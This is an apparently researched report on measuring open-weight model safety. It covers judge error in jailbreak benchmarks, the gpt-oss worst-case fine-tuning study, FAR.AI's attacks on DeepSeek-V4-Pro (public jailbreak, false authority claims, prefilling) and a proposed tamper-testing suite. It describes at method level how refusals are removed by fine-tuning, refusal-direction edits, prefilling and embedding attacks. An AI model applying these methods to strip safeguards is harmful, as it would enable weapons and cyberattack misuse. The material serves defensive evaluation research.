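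Judge errors can also make a difference between models look more certain than it is. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed OpenAI's comparison of its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 StrongREJECT prompts. The automated judge rated o1 safe on about 87.5% of prompts and Claude on 78.9%, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated them safe on 92% and 90%, which is not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had underrated the safety of both models, but Claude's by more. A confidence interval does not account for this kind of error, and a larger sample would have made the wrong conclusion look firmer. Beyer and colleagues note that OpenAI's broader findings hold up because they also rest on larger internal tests.

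### Many attempts, many chances for error

Many tests count a request as a success if any of K answers is harmful. If a judge wrongly marks a share f of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − f)^K

With a 1% false-positive rate and 100 harmless answers, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| False-positive rate | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
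|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 5.8% | 5.8% | 45% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The last two rates come from real judges. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 2.3% for its automated evaluator, based on 600 answers labelled by security testers who were not experts in the subjects. JADES had the lowest rate of the six methods on the larger of Mu's two datasets, at 5.8%.

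The table shows something close to the worst case, because real judges' errors tend to cluster on certain requests. Suppose the judge never errs on 95% of requests but wrongly flags 20% of the harmless answers to the other 5%. Its overall error rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts only about 5% of requests would be false successes.

Sampling more answers per request makes the evaluator less likely to miss harm altogether. The evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 23.6% of truly harmful answers overall, and 33% in biology. At the overall rate, if a model gives five harmful answers to the same request and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is below 0.1%. The evaluator therefore mainly understates harm when each request gets one answer, but mainly overstates it when each gets hundreds, because false positives accumulate.

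Repeated attempts matter most when the attacker has the weights, because no provider can charge for each answer or limit the rate of requests. A test that takes one answer per request therefore represents this attacker poorly, particularly if it uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Beyer and colleagues report that testing with a single greedy answer is the usual practice and makes models look safer than they are under ordinary sampling.

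But real successes accumulate over repeated attempts by the same formula. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, 100 attempts per request will produce at least one harmful answer for about 63% of requests. A reported rate of 63% could therefore mean that a persistent attacker can often get harmful answers from the model, or that the model is safe and the judge occasionally marks a harmless answer as harmful.

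Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, unmodified and with ordinary sampling settings. In their main experiment, which used one answer per request, none of the three judges had found a success. With 100 answers per request, keyword matching counted a success on every request and the Qwen3 judge on half of them. Nguyen and colleagues see this as a sign that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. That is plausible, but they had not checked the Qwen3 judge against human ratings. If it graded all 100 answers, a false-positive rate of 0.7% per answer could have produced the 50% on its own.

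### Answers from tampered models

None of these audits used human labels on answers from a model whose weights an attacker had changed. Developers mostly validate judges on answers from ordinary chat models, and tampering can change a model's writing style as well as which requests it answers.

Defended models give some idea of what can go wrong. Circuit breaking often makes a model produce garbled text when a request touches on a hazardous subject. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which a judge had a higher false-positive rate on such models than on ordinary ones. Tampering can produce similar text. Embedding attacks sometimes left Llama 2 repeating a phrase, and heavy fine-tuning can leave a model that writes confident nonsense. A judge may mark this as harmful because it stays on the subject and contains no refusal. (Whether a coherent answer would actually work is a separate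 question.)

Other attacks could lead a judge to miss real harm. When FAR.AI prefilled the reasoning of some models, they wrote out harmful instructions and then refused in their final answer. A judge given both parts has to rate harmful instructions followed by an apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences about which source was safer by up to 98%. Larger judges were not consistently more resistant. Fine-tuning on books, one of TamperBench's attacks, might also push a model towards the narrative style that made HarmBench's judge miss harmful answers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

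A change in style also makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers from the original model and 10% of those from the modified one, measured harm rises even if the modified model produces no more harmful answers. Using the same judge for both models does not solve the problem, because its error rate changes with the style of the answers.

### Getting a more reliable count

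The most direct remedy is for people to read some of the answers. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 examples for every new attack or defence, to make sure the judge still works on the resulting text. For open-weight models, these checks should cover every kind of tampering as well as every kind of prompt. A check of this size can find serious faults but gives only a rough estimate of precision. If people confirm 90 of 100 answers marked harmful, the judge's true precision could be between about 82% and 95%. People also mislabel answers, especially when they don't know the subject.

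The tester can then use the human labels to correct the reported rate, but precision measured on one attack may not apply to another. With the error rates from *AI Security Leaderboard*, an evaluator judging 1,000 answers, 500 of them harmful, would correctly flag 382 and wrongly flag about 12, a precision of 97%. If only 10 of the 1,000 were harmful, it would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 23, and its precision would fall to 25%. The evaluator's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second has far fewer harmful answers to flag correctly and more harmless ones to flag wrongly.

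Multiplying by precision also ignores the harm that the judge missed. In the first example, the evaluator reports 39% and the corrected figure is 38%, though the true rate is 50%. When there is one answer per request and the tester also knows the share m of harmful answers that the judge misses, a better estimate is

true rate = (reported rate − f)/(1 − f − m)

This gives 50%. A developer who publishes only the precision-corrected figure may be understating the danger.

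Tests with many attempts need a further safeguard. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several answers that the judge marks as harmful for each request, instead of stopping at the first. If the judge has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, the chance of at least five false positives among 100 harmless answers is about 0.3%, compared with 63% for at least one. But a rule that requires five would also count a model as safe if it gave one truly dangerous answer in 100, and an attacker may need only one. When only a few answers are flagged, it would be better for a person to read them.

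Another option is to run the judge several times on the same answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) notes that a judge with sampled verdicts can give different verdicts on different calls, and proposes counting a jailbreak only if every call returns "harmful". If the judge randomly flags a harmless answer 10% of the time, five independent calls will all flag it only once in 100,000 cases. But a harmful answer that the judge flags 90% of the time would be counted in only 59% of cases. Repeated calls also don't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time, such as treating a translation of the request as an answer.

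Keeping only requests that are easy to judge makes scoring more accurate, but it may leave out subjects in which harm is hard to recognise. *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected 41 requests on which the judges did best, which raised their average accuracy to 70% from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures).

Anyone testing a defence also has to check for over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report refusals of harmless prompts next to every robustness result. The prompts should sound dangerous but be clearly harmless, like a question about how to stab a balloon. These tests take little compute because they need only one answer per prompt. They complement a utility constraint, since a model can do well on a general exam and still refuse reasonable requests.

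Finally, attacks should be compared using similar budgets. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request against the nested-fiction attack on Vicuna. The rewriting attack did better by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 answers and the nested-fiction attack only one, but worse by 50 points when each could generate at most five. This change also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the answer limit may not explain the whole reversal.

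Attacks that produce the same number of answers can take very different amounts of effort. GCG's default settings take 256,000 forward passes through the model for each request, while a fine-tuning attack requires training once and then almost no effort per answer. Beyer and colleagues suggest fixing either the budget or the success rate when comparing attacks, and they describe computing operations, processor time and money as useful measures of effort. For open-weight models, the tester could plot harm against total effort, including any training. Fine-tuning might take a lot of effort per answer for an attacker with one question, but very little for an attacker with a thousand.

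## Measuring dangerous capability once refusals are gone

An attacker who has the weights can usually remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning, as *Illusory Safety* (2025) confirmed for models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After that, the risk depends on what the model knows and can do. Two models that refuse 99% of harmful requests can therefore pose very different risks once their weights are public.

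### Compliance, correct content and practical help

For an attacker who sends a model a harmful request, the chance of getting real help is

p(real help) = p(complies) × p(correct | complies) × p(useful | correct)

Jailbreak benchmarks mostly estimate the probability that a model complies with a request. In an invented example, two models both comply with 95% of requests after tampering. If 20% of the first model's answers are correct and 10% of those correct answers are useful to the attacker, the probability that a request produces real help is 0.019. If the figures for the second model are 80% and 50%, the probability is 0.38, or 20 times as high. A refusal test before release could give both models the same score.

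Reports of successful jailbreaks often show that the model complied but not whether its answers were correct. CBS News describes how Mindgard, an AI security company, got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents, but does not report whether an expert checked them. Checking requires expertise or a set of questions with known answers, and publishing such a set for real weapons would be dangerous.

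Practical help is harder to measure because it depends on the user. A correct answer adds little if the user could have found it with a search engine, or lacks the laboratory skill to act on it. The most direct test would be to give a model to some people but not others and compare how far they get. Developers more often use harmless substitutes, such as asking a model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

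### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible to find out how capable a determined attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier reports on open-weight models, including Google's on Gemma and Meta's on Llama 3, had instead estimated harm from how often the released version refused.

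The researchers imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, in which the model tried out answers to unsafe requests and training reinforced the ones that complied. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

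Next they trained for capability in biology, using a web browser and a mix of public and internal data. They compared the resulting model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a non-refusing version of o3, OpenAI's hosted reasoning model.

| Biology test | What the model has to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
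|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
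| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

The Gryphon test shows why a refusal score is not enough to measure dangerous capability. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even with training aimed at that skill.

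Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars could get much of the same benefit. Having many copies of the model vote on an answer did not help. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in pretraining, but this had no obvious effect on the scores.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

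### Why cybersecurity training achieved less

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on that test than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. They also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attack takes a long chain of steps. No model, including o3, completed any of the five without hints.

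The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped either. The model usually failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

An attacker can also let the model try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect by fitting this curve to their results:

share of challenges solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

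Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for how a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, but if α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts would probably attract attention on a live system, but an attacker could make them unnoticed when searching a copy of open-source code for flaws.

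### Outside review and the release decision

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model counts as High in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this level. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b also fell below High in both biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss-120b.

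OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results. They did not repeat the fine-tuning, which OpenAI says would have taken too many resources. METR (2025), a research non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

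The review led OpenAI to correct an early version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and to add training data closer to what the test measures. ProtocolQA was especially important because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations.

METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to High. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its published account, and it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

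### What the study left untested

All eight tests in OpenAI's "Biological and Chemical" category were about biology. None measured whether a novice with the model could get further in a laboratory than one without it. Wallace and colleagues did not train the model for AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because they considered it far from High capability in that area. They worked only on the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

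*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges that its experiments may have underestimated the maximum capability. The training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The experiments used simple tools and did not include restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. METR adds that the threat model excluded better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the result.

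The conclusion also depends on the tools available in 2025. Anyone can still download gpt-oss and combine it with better software, better data or a newer training method.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Few developers can spend as much on such a test as OpenAI. In July 2025, FAR.AI published a cheaper alternative, a free toolkit that removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning or refusal-direction removal and tests the model before and after. It does not train the model to become more capable. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) applied it to Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*.

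Dombrowski and colleagues measure compliance on open-ended harmful requests, 283 of them about biological weapons, and knowledge on the multiple-choice WMDP test. The WMDP questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. If a model does refuse, the toolkit reads off which of the four options it considers most probable, so a refusal doesn't count as ignorance. The two results give an estimate of "effective dangerous capability":

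E = compliance rate × WMDP accuracy

The safety gap is the value of E for the modified model minus its value for the original.

For biology, most of the original Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of requests, which kept E below 0.05 at every size except 70 billion parameters. The modified models complied with up to 95%. WMDP-Bio accuracy barely changed when the safeguards were removed, but it rose with model size, from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. The gap in E between the original and modified models therefore widened with size, and the Qwen-2.5 models followed the same pattern. Testing only the original models would have shown almost none of this growth in dangerous capability.

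If both models complied with 95% of requests, E would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. These values understate the difference in knowledge, because guessing alone gives an accuracy of 25%. After correcting for guessing, accuracy doubles from about 40% for the smallest model to about 80% for the largest.

The product is also accurate only if compliance and knowledge are unrelated. A model that complies with half of the requests and knows half of the answers gets an E of 0.25, but the true figure is 0 if it complies only with requests it can't answer, and 0.5 if it complies only with those it can. This problem mostly disappears once a model complies with nearly everything. A more lasting weakness, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model may be worse at answering open-ended dangerous questions than harmless multiple-choice ones.

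Removing refusals by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to open-ended trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while refusal-direction removal had almost no effect on it. WMDP scores did not show this difference. The fine-tuning used only 51 harmful examples, and a more careful attacker might do less damage. The 405-billion-parameter model was too large for the toolkit's own removal methods, so Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned a compressed version separately and did not try refusal-direction removal on it.

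The toolkit is useful for detecting capability growth within a model family, but it can't show that a model is safe to release. An accuracy of 85% on WMDP-Bio also leaves little room to distinguish among newer, stronger models.

### What other developers and governments test

In 2026, Casper and colleagues still knew of no other study like OpenAI's. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers tested their models with the safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither the methods nor the results. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 included a short test of whether the model complied with requests about subjects such as fraud and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models.

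Tests of the released version can still help. The cybersecurity scores for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro give some idea of what the model can do, but they don't measure how much capability an attacker could add by training it on the kind of data Moonshot left out.

Government testers have the resources for more extensive evaluations. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud processors and tested it on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%, based on a subset of the challenges, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

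These results are more relevant to an open-weight release than another refusal score would be, because they measure abilities that remain after someone removes the safeguards. But CAISI's published evaluation covers only capability and cost. It includes no tests of the safeguards or of a modified copy of the model, and no questions designed to measure help with biological weapons.

The UK AI Security Institute has contributed to research on tampering, including the private attack in the unlearning experiment by Che and colleagues. Regulation has been slower to adapt. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a Brussels think tank report, judged that existing governance frameworks were not equipped for models that developers cannot recall and whose safeguards users can remove.

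### DeepSeek-V4-Pro under attack

FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards, which CAISI had not tested. On 11 May 2026 it reported in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every direct request about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but that three attacks through DeepSeek's official API succeeded almost every time.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Time spent | Success rate |
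|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | User message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Claim of special authority | User message and system prompt | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilling | User message, system prompt and start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The public jailbreak was written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked unchanged on the new model. The first two attacks need only text, but the third also needs an API that accepts prefills. FAR.AI did not alter the weights in any of them.

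Full access could hardly have raised these success rates. For this model, it matters more how much further training could add to what it can already do, which neither FAR.AI nor CAISI tested. FAR.AI reports that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, but gives no scores for this. It also does not state how many requests it sent or how it judged the answers.

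### Marginal risk

Developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already get. If C(M) is a model's dangerous capability after the best available modification, then

marginal risk of M = C(M) − the highest C among models already available

Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than it had in OpenAI's earlier releases, because OpenAI could do little about gpt-oss after release. There is a good case for this, since withholding a model does little to stop an attacker if an equally capable one is already on Hugging Face, and it deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool.

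The comparison in the gpt-oss study was also conservative in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned their own model but not the open-weight models they compared it with. They therefore probably underestimated the capability already available. In a more even comparison, using gpt-oss without the extra training or browsing, another open-weight model scored about as well or better on most biology tests.

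Each release raises the baseline for measuring the marginal risk of the next. If ten successive models each score 3 points above the best one available, each developer can call its contribution small, yet capability has risen by 30 points. gpt-oss did significantly better than its open-weight rivals on TroubleshootingBench, and another developer could now match it and report no marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues write that developers should also consider absolute risk, since a series of small steps could bring open-weight models to High or beyond.

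Models with the same score can pose different risks, because one that is easier to run or fine-tune can put the same capability within reach of more people. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, for example, are several times larger than gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use and reliability among the factors they did not measure.

Hosted models are a poor baseline because their providers can block users or withdraw the model. They are more useful as an early warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as having High capability in biology. CAISI did not measure biology, but if the eight-month lag it estimated also held there, open-weight models would have reached a similar level by about March 2026. The August 2025 finding that gpt-oss added little is therefore no guide to the risk of a model released now.

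Marginal risk is a reasonable way to compare two similar releases, but it can't be the only test. Developers also need to set a fixed limit before they see the results and tell outsiders what it is.

### The July 2026 letter on open weights

The argument became a public dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley was alarmed by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. It also reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it.

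The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that the models carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban because defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use, and outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can inspect. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack on its servers, which supports the point about defenders.

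Anthropic did not sign. In a reply the company published, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disputed the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population against it would take years. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and said the tests would have to be global to work.

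Both sides have commercial interests. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or services that open models make more valuable, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, thinks closer scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release theirs. Amodei's proposal would reduce that danger by exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

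The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That works better for hosted models, whose providers can respond after the first harm. With open weights, by the time harm is demonstrated, the developer can no longer withhold the model, so testing before release matters more. Amodei's proposal fits that need better, but he does not specify that the tests should include modified versions of the model. If they covered only the version a developer plans to publish, they would have the same flaw Wallace and colleagues found in the reports on Gemma and Llama 3.

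## What a complete test suite for an open-weight model contains

A developer about to publish a model's weights can already run most of the attacks described so far, but must combine several tools and build the missing parts. Casper and colleagues write that no framework comes close to covering all the ways to tamper with a model, so published results are piecemeal and hard to compare. They read the technical documents of ten widely downloaded model families and found published tampering tests only for gpt-oss.

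Three free toolkits cover much of this test suite. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), from the Technical University of Munich, implements twelve attacks on a model's input, including an embedding attack, but none that change the weights or write the opening of the answer. TamperBench focuses on fine-tuning. FAR.AI's Safety Gap Toolkit removes a model's refusals and then tests the model's knowledge. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) lists jailbreak-based fine-tuning, activation steering and adversarial attacks as the toolkit's main gaps, and invites others to add them.

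### The nine layers

The specification below has one row for each kind of test. "None" in the last column means HarmBench, JailbreakBench and these three toolkits all omit the layer, and "Partial" means they cover only some of it.

| Layer | Access assumed | Attacker it represents | Measure | Budget unit | Existing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Text input | A customer of a hosted service, or anyone who copies a jailbreak from the internet | Share of requests that get a harmful answer, with refusals of harmless requests alongside | Answers per request | HarmBench, JailbreakBench, AdversariaLLM |
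| Adaptive prompt search | Text input, plus gradients to find the text | Someone with time or computing power who can send only text | Share of requests that get a harmful answer at each stage of the search | Queries or forward passes | HarmBench, AdversariaLLM |
| Control of generation | Start of the answer and sampling settings | Someone who runs a downloaded copy without changing it | Share of requests with harmful content in the reasoning or the final answer | Openings tried, times answers sampled | Partial: AdversariaLLM for repeated sampling, none for prefilling |
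| Embeddings and activations | Gradients and activations | A programmer with a copy of the model | Harm score, with a check that the answers are coherent | Forward and backward passes | Partial: AdversariaLLM and TamperBench for embeddings, none for optimised changes to activations |
| Weight edits and compression | Weights, without training | A user of a free refusal-removal program, or someone shrinking the model to fit a laptop | Harm score before and after the change | Edited copies tried | Partial: Safety Gap Toolkit for refusal-direction removal, none for compression or merging |
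| Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights | A company adapting the model with no harmful intent | Rise in harm score after training on harmless data | Training steps and examples | TamperBench |
| Harmful fine-tuning with search | Weights | A determined attacker who tries many settings | Highest harm score above the utility floor | Total training steps over all trials | TamperBench |
| Combined attacks | Everything above | An attacker who stacks one method on another | Highest harm score above the utility floor | Total computing cost | None |
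| Capability tests on the modified model | Weights, plus tools such as web search | An attacker who needs answers that work | Accuracy on tests of dangerous knowledge, and success at practical tasks | Training cost plus cost per task | Partial: Safety Gap Toolkit and TamperBench for multiple-choice tests, none for added capability training |

The first two layers also apply to hosted models, so the tester should allow only text that a customer could type. Attacks such as GCG search over tokens, and some token sequences cannot come from typed text because the software would split the same characters into different tokens. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation for such sequences, whereas older tools checked the attacker's suffix on its own. In 94% of 3,000 GCG runs, its filter caught impossible sequences that existing filters had let through. From the third layer down, the tester should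 switch the filter off.

The suite should test compression mainly because so many people compress models for ordinary reasons. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning deletes the weights that seem to matter least. Merging, which blends the weights of two models, is also common. Casper and colleagues cite work in which each of these weakened a model's safety, but report that nobody has yet tested them as attacks against defences built to resist tampering. Che and colleagues cite a finding that quantization can also undo unlearning. A developer whose model refuses reliably at full precision therefore still needs to test the compressed versions that most people will download.

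The success rate of a combined attack is hard to predict from the success rates of its parts. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested refusal-direction removal and prefilling separately and together. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model defended with SEAM, prefilling succeeded on 20% of BeaverTails requests, refusal-direction removal on 41%, and the two together on 80%. On the 8-billion-parameter version, adding prefilling to refusal-direction removal lowered the success rate on AdvBench from 96% to 88%.

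Testing every combination of attacks is infeasible, since taking just one attack from each of the first seven layers already gives 21 pairs. It makes sense to start with pairs that remove different obstacles, such as an edit that stops refusals paired with a search tool that supplies missing knowledge.

### Reporting harm as a curve

The formula in the first section gives the worst-case harm for a single budget B. Calculating it over the tested attacks for a range of budgets gives a curve. The curve never falls as B grows, because a larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does. Readers can then look up the harm at the budget of the attacker they worry about, instead of relying on the budget the tester chose.

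Testing with only one limit on the number of attempts per request can hide much of a model's vulnerability. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested an automated prompt attack on four open-weight models with different limits. With ten attempts, the attack succeeded on every request for Qwen3-8B and on 96% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so more attempts could add almost nothing. For the gpt-oss models, most of the increase in success came between 10 and 50 attempts. A benchmark that stopped at ten would have recorded a real difference between the models but missed most of that increase.

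Kuo and colleagues' experiment on refusal-direction removal gives a similar curve for an attack on the weights. With randomly chosen edits, the success rate against the SEAM model on BeaverTails was 4% with one edited copy, 16% with five, 26% with ten, 39% with twenty and 73% with all 96.

The horizontal axis needs a unit that works for every layer, and money is the most practical. For prompt attacks, *AI Security Leaderboard* already estimates the dollar cost of finding a reusable jailbreak for each model and type of harm. Its estimate depends partly on the price a provider charges per query. For a downloaded model, the tester would use the cost of computing time instead. Since prices change, the tester should also publish the number of training steps, model passes and answers.

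One cost figure still hides the difference between finding an attack and using it. *AdversariaLLM* records the two separately, because some attacks need a long search but few answers and others the reverse. If F is the one-off cost and v the cost of each answer, then n answers cost

F + n × v

Suppose fine-tuning costs $20 once plus 1 cent per answer, while a prompt search costs $2 for each new request (invented figures). The prompt search costs less in total for up to ten requests, and fine-tuning costs less for eleven or more. Someone who downloads an already modified copy pays almost none of the $20, so this comparison applies only to the first attacker.

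The report should also show the utility floor, ideally with separate curves for a utility loss of up to 10%, up to 20% and no limit. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.39 between changes in harm, measured by StrongREJECT, and changes in ability, measured by MMLU-Pro, so a tester cannot infer one from the other. They also found that a combination of ability tests is more reliable than any single one.

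### A hypothetical example

Models A and B and all the figures below are invented. Both models score 60% on a general exam, and the tester sets ε at 0.1, so a modified copy must score at least 54%. Harm is the share of 300 requests that get a harmful answer.

| Layer (hypothetical results) | Cost of attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | $1 | 3% | 3% |
| Adaptive prompt search | $100 | 12% | 12% |
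| Control of generation | $2 | 84% | 15% |
| Embeddings and activations | $5 | 86% | 18% |
| Weight edits and compression | $8 | 90% | 22% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | $10 | 30% | 6% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, short search | $100 | 93% | 45% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, long search | $1,000 | 95% | 88% |
| Combined attacks | $1,000 | 96% | 91% |
| Dangerous-knowledge test on the most harmful copy (guessing gives 25%) | – | 78% correct | 40% correct |

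A jailbreak leaderboard would show the two models as equal, at 12%. The curves are very different:

| Budget for one attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 3% | 3% |
| $10 | 90% | 22% |
| $100 | 93% | 45% |
| $1,000 | 96% | 91% |

Suppose the short search on model B also produced a copy that gave harmful answers to 80% of requests but scored only 41% on the exam. That score is below the floor, so the entry for $100 is still 45%. The tester should still report the 80%, since some harms require little ability from the model.

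At $1,000, A and B comply almost equally often, but after correcting for guessing, A scores about 71% on the dangerous-knowledge test and B scores 20%. Multiplying these scores by the compliance rates gives about 0.68 for A and 0.18 for B. B's developer might have filtered the training data, which would leave an attacker with a model that complies but has little dangerous knowledge.

A test that every model fails at full strength is still useful if it also measures weaker attacks. All 21 models in TamperBench ended with high harm scores, as do both invented models here. But the defended models in TamperBench, which all failed against full-strength fine-tuning, differed widely under a weak attack. That difference matters to a company worried about accidental damage or to a service that limits fine-tuning.

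The objection is partly right when the curves meet at a very low cost. If it costs $5 to break one model's refusals and $50 to break another's, the difference will matter to hardly any serious attacker. But when every model fails, the developer still learns not to count refusals as protection after release. The developer then has to base the decision on the capability tests, where models can differ a great deal.

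### How much work the suite requires

Running nine attacks with 40 trials each takes 360 attack runs per model. TamperBench used 321 because Hossain and colleagues ran the demanding embedding attack only once. Each trial of that attack is equivalent to seven or eight fine-tuning runs, so running all 40 would bring the total to the equivalent of 600 to 640 runs.

The Effective Altruism Forum estimate puts the cost of training a model of about 7 billion parameters at about 2 cents per step. TamperBench's search picks one of six training lengths between 16 and 1,024 steps. If it picked each equally often, the average run would take 333 steps and cost just under $7. The 321 runs would then cost about $2,200, and the complete set of 360 between $4,000 and $4,300. These figures exclude failed runs, staff time and the cost of generating answers. If each trial uses the full StrongREJECT set of 313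 requests and TamperBench's 560 exam questions, 360 trials produce about 314,000 answers.

The remaining layers add relatively little computation. Prefilling at the scale of FAR.AI's 50-model study requires about 21,000 answers per model, and testing 96 edited copies of the model on 300 requests each requires about 29,000. Prompt search is slower. The six-attack benchmark that Beyer and colleagues built takes about 144 hours of processor time.

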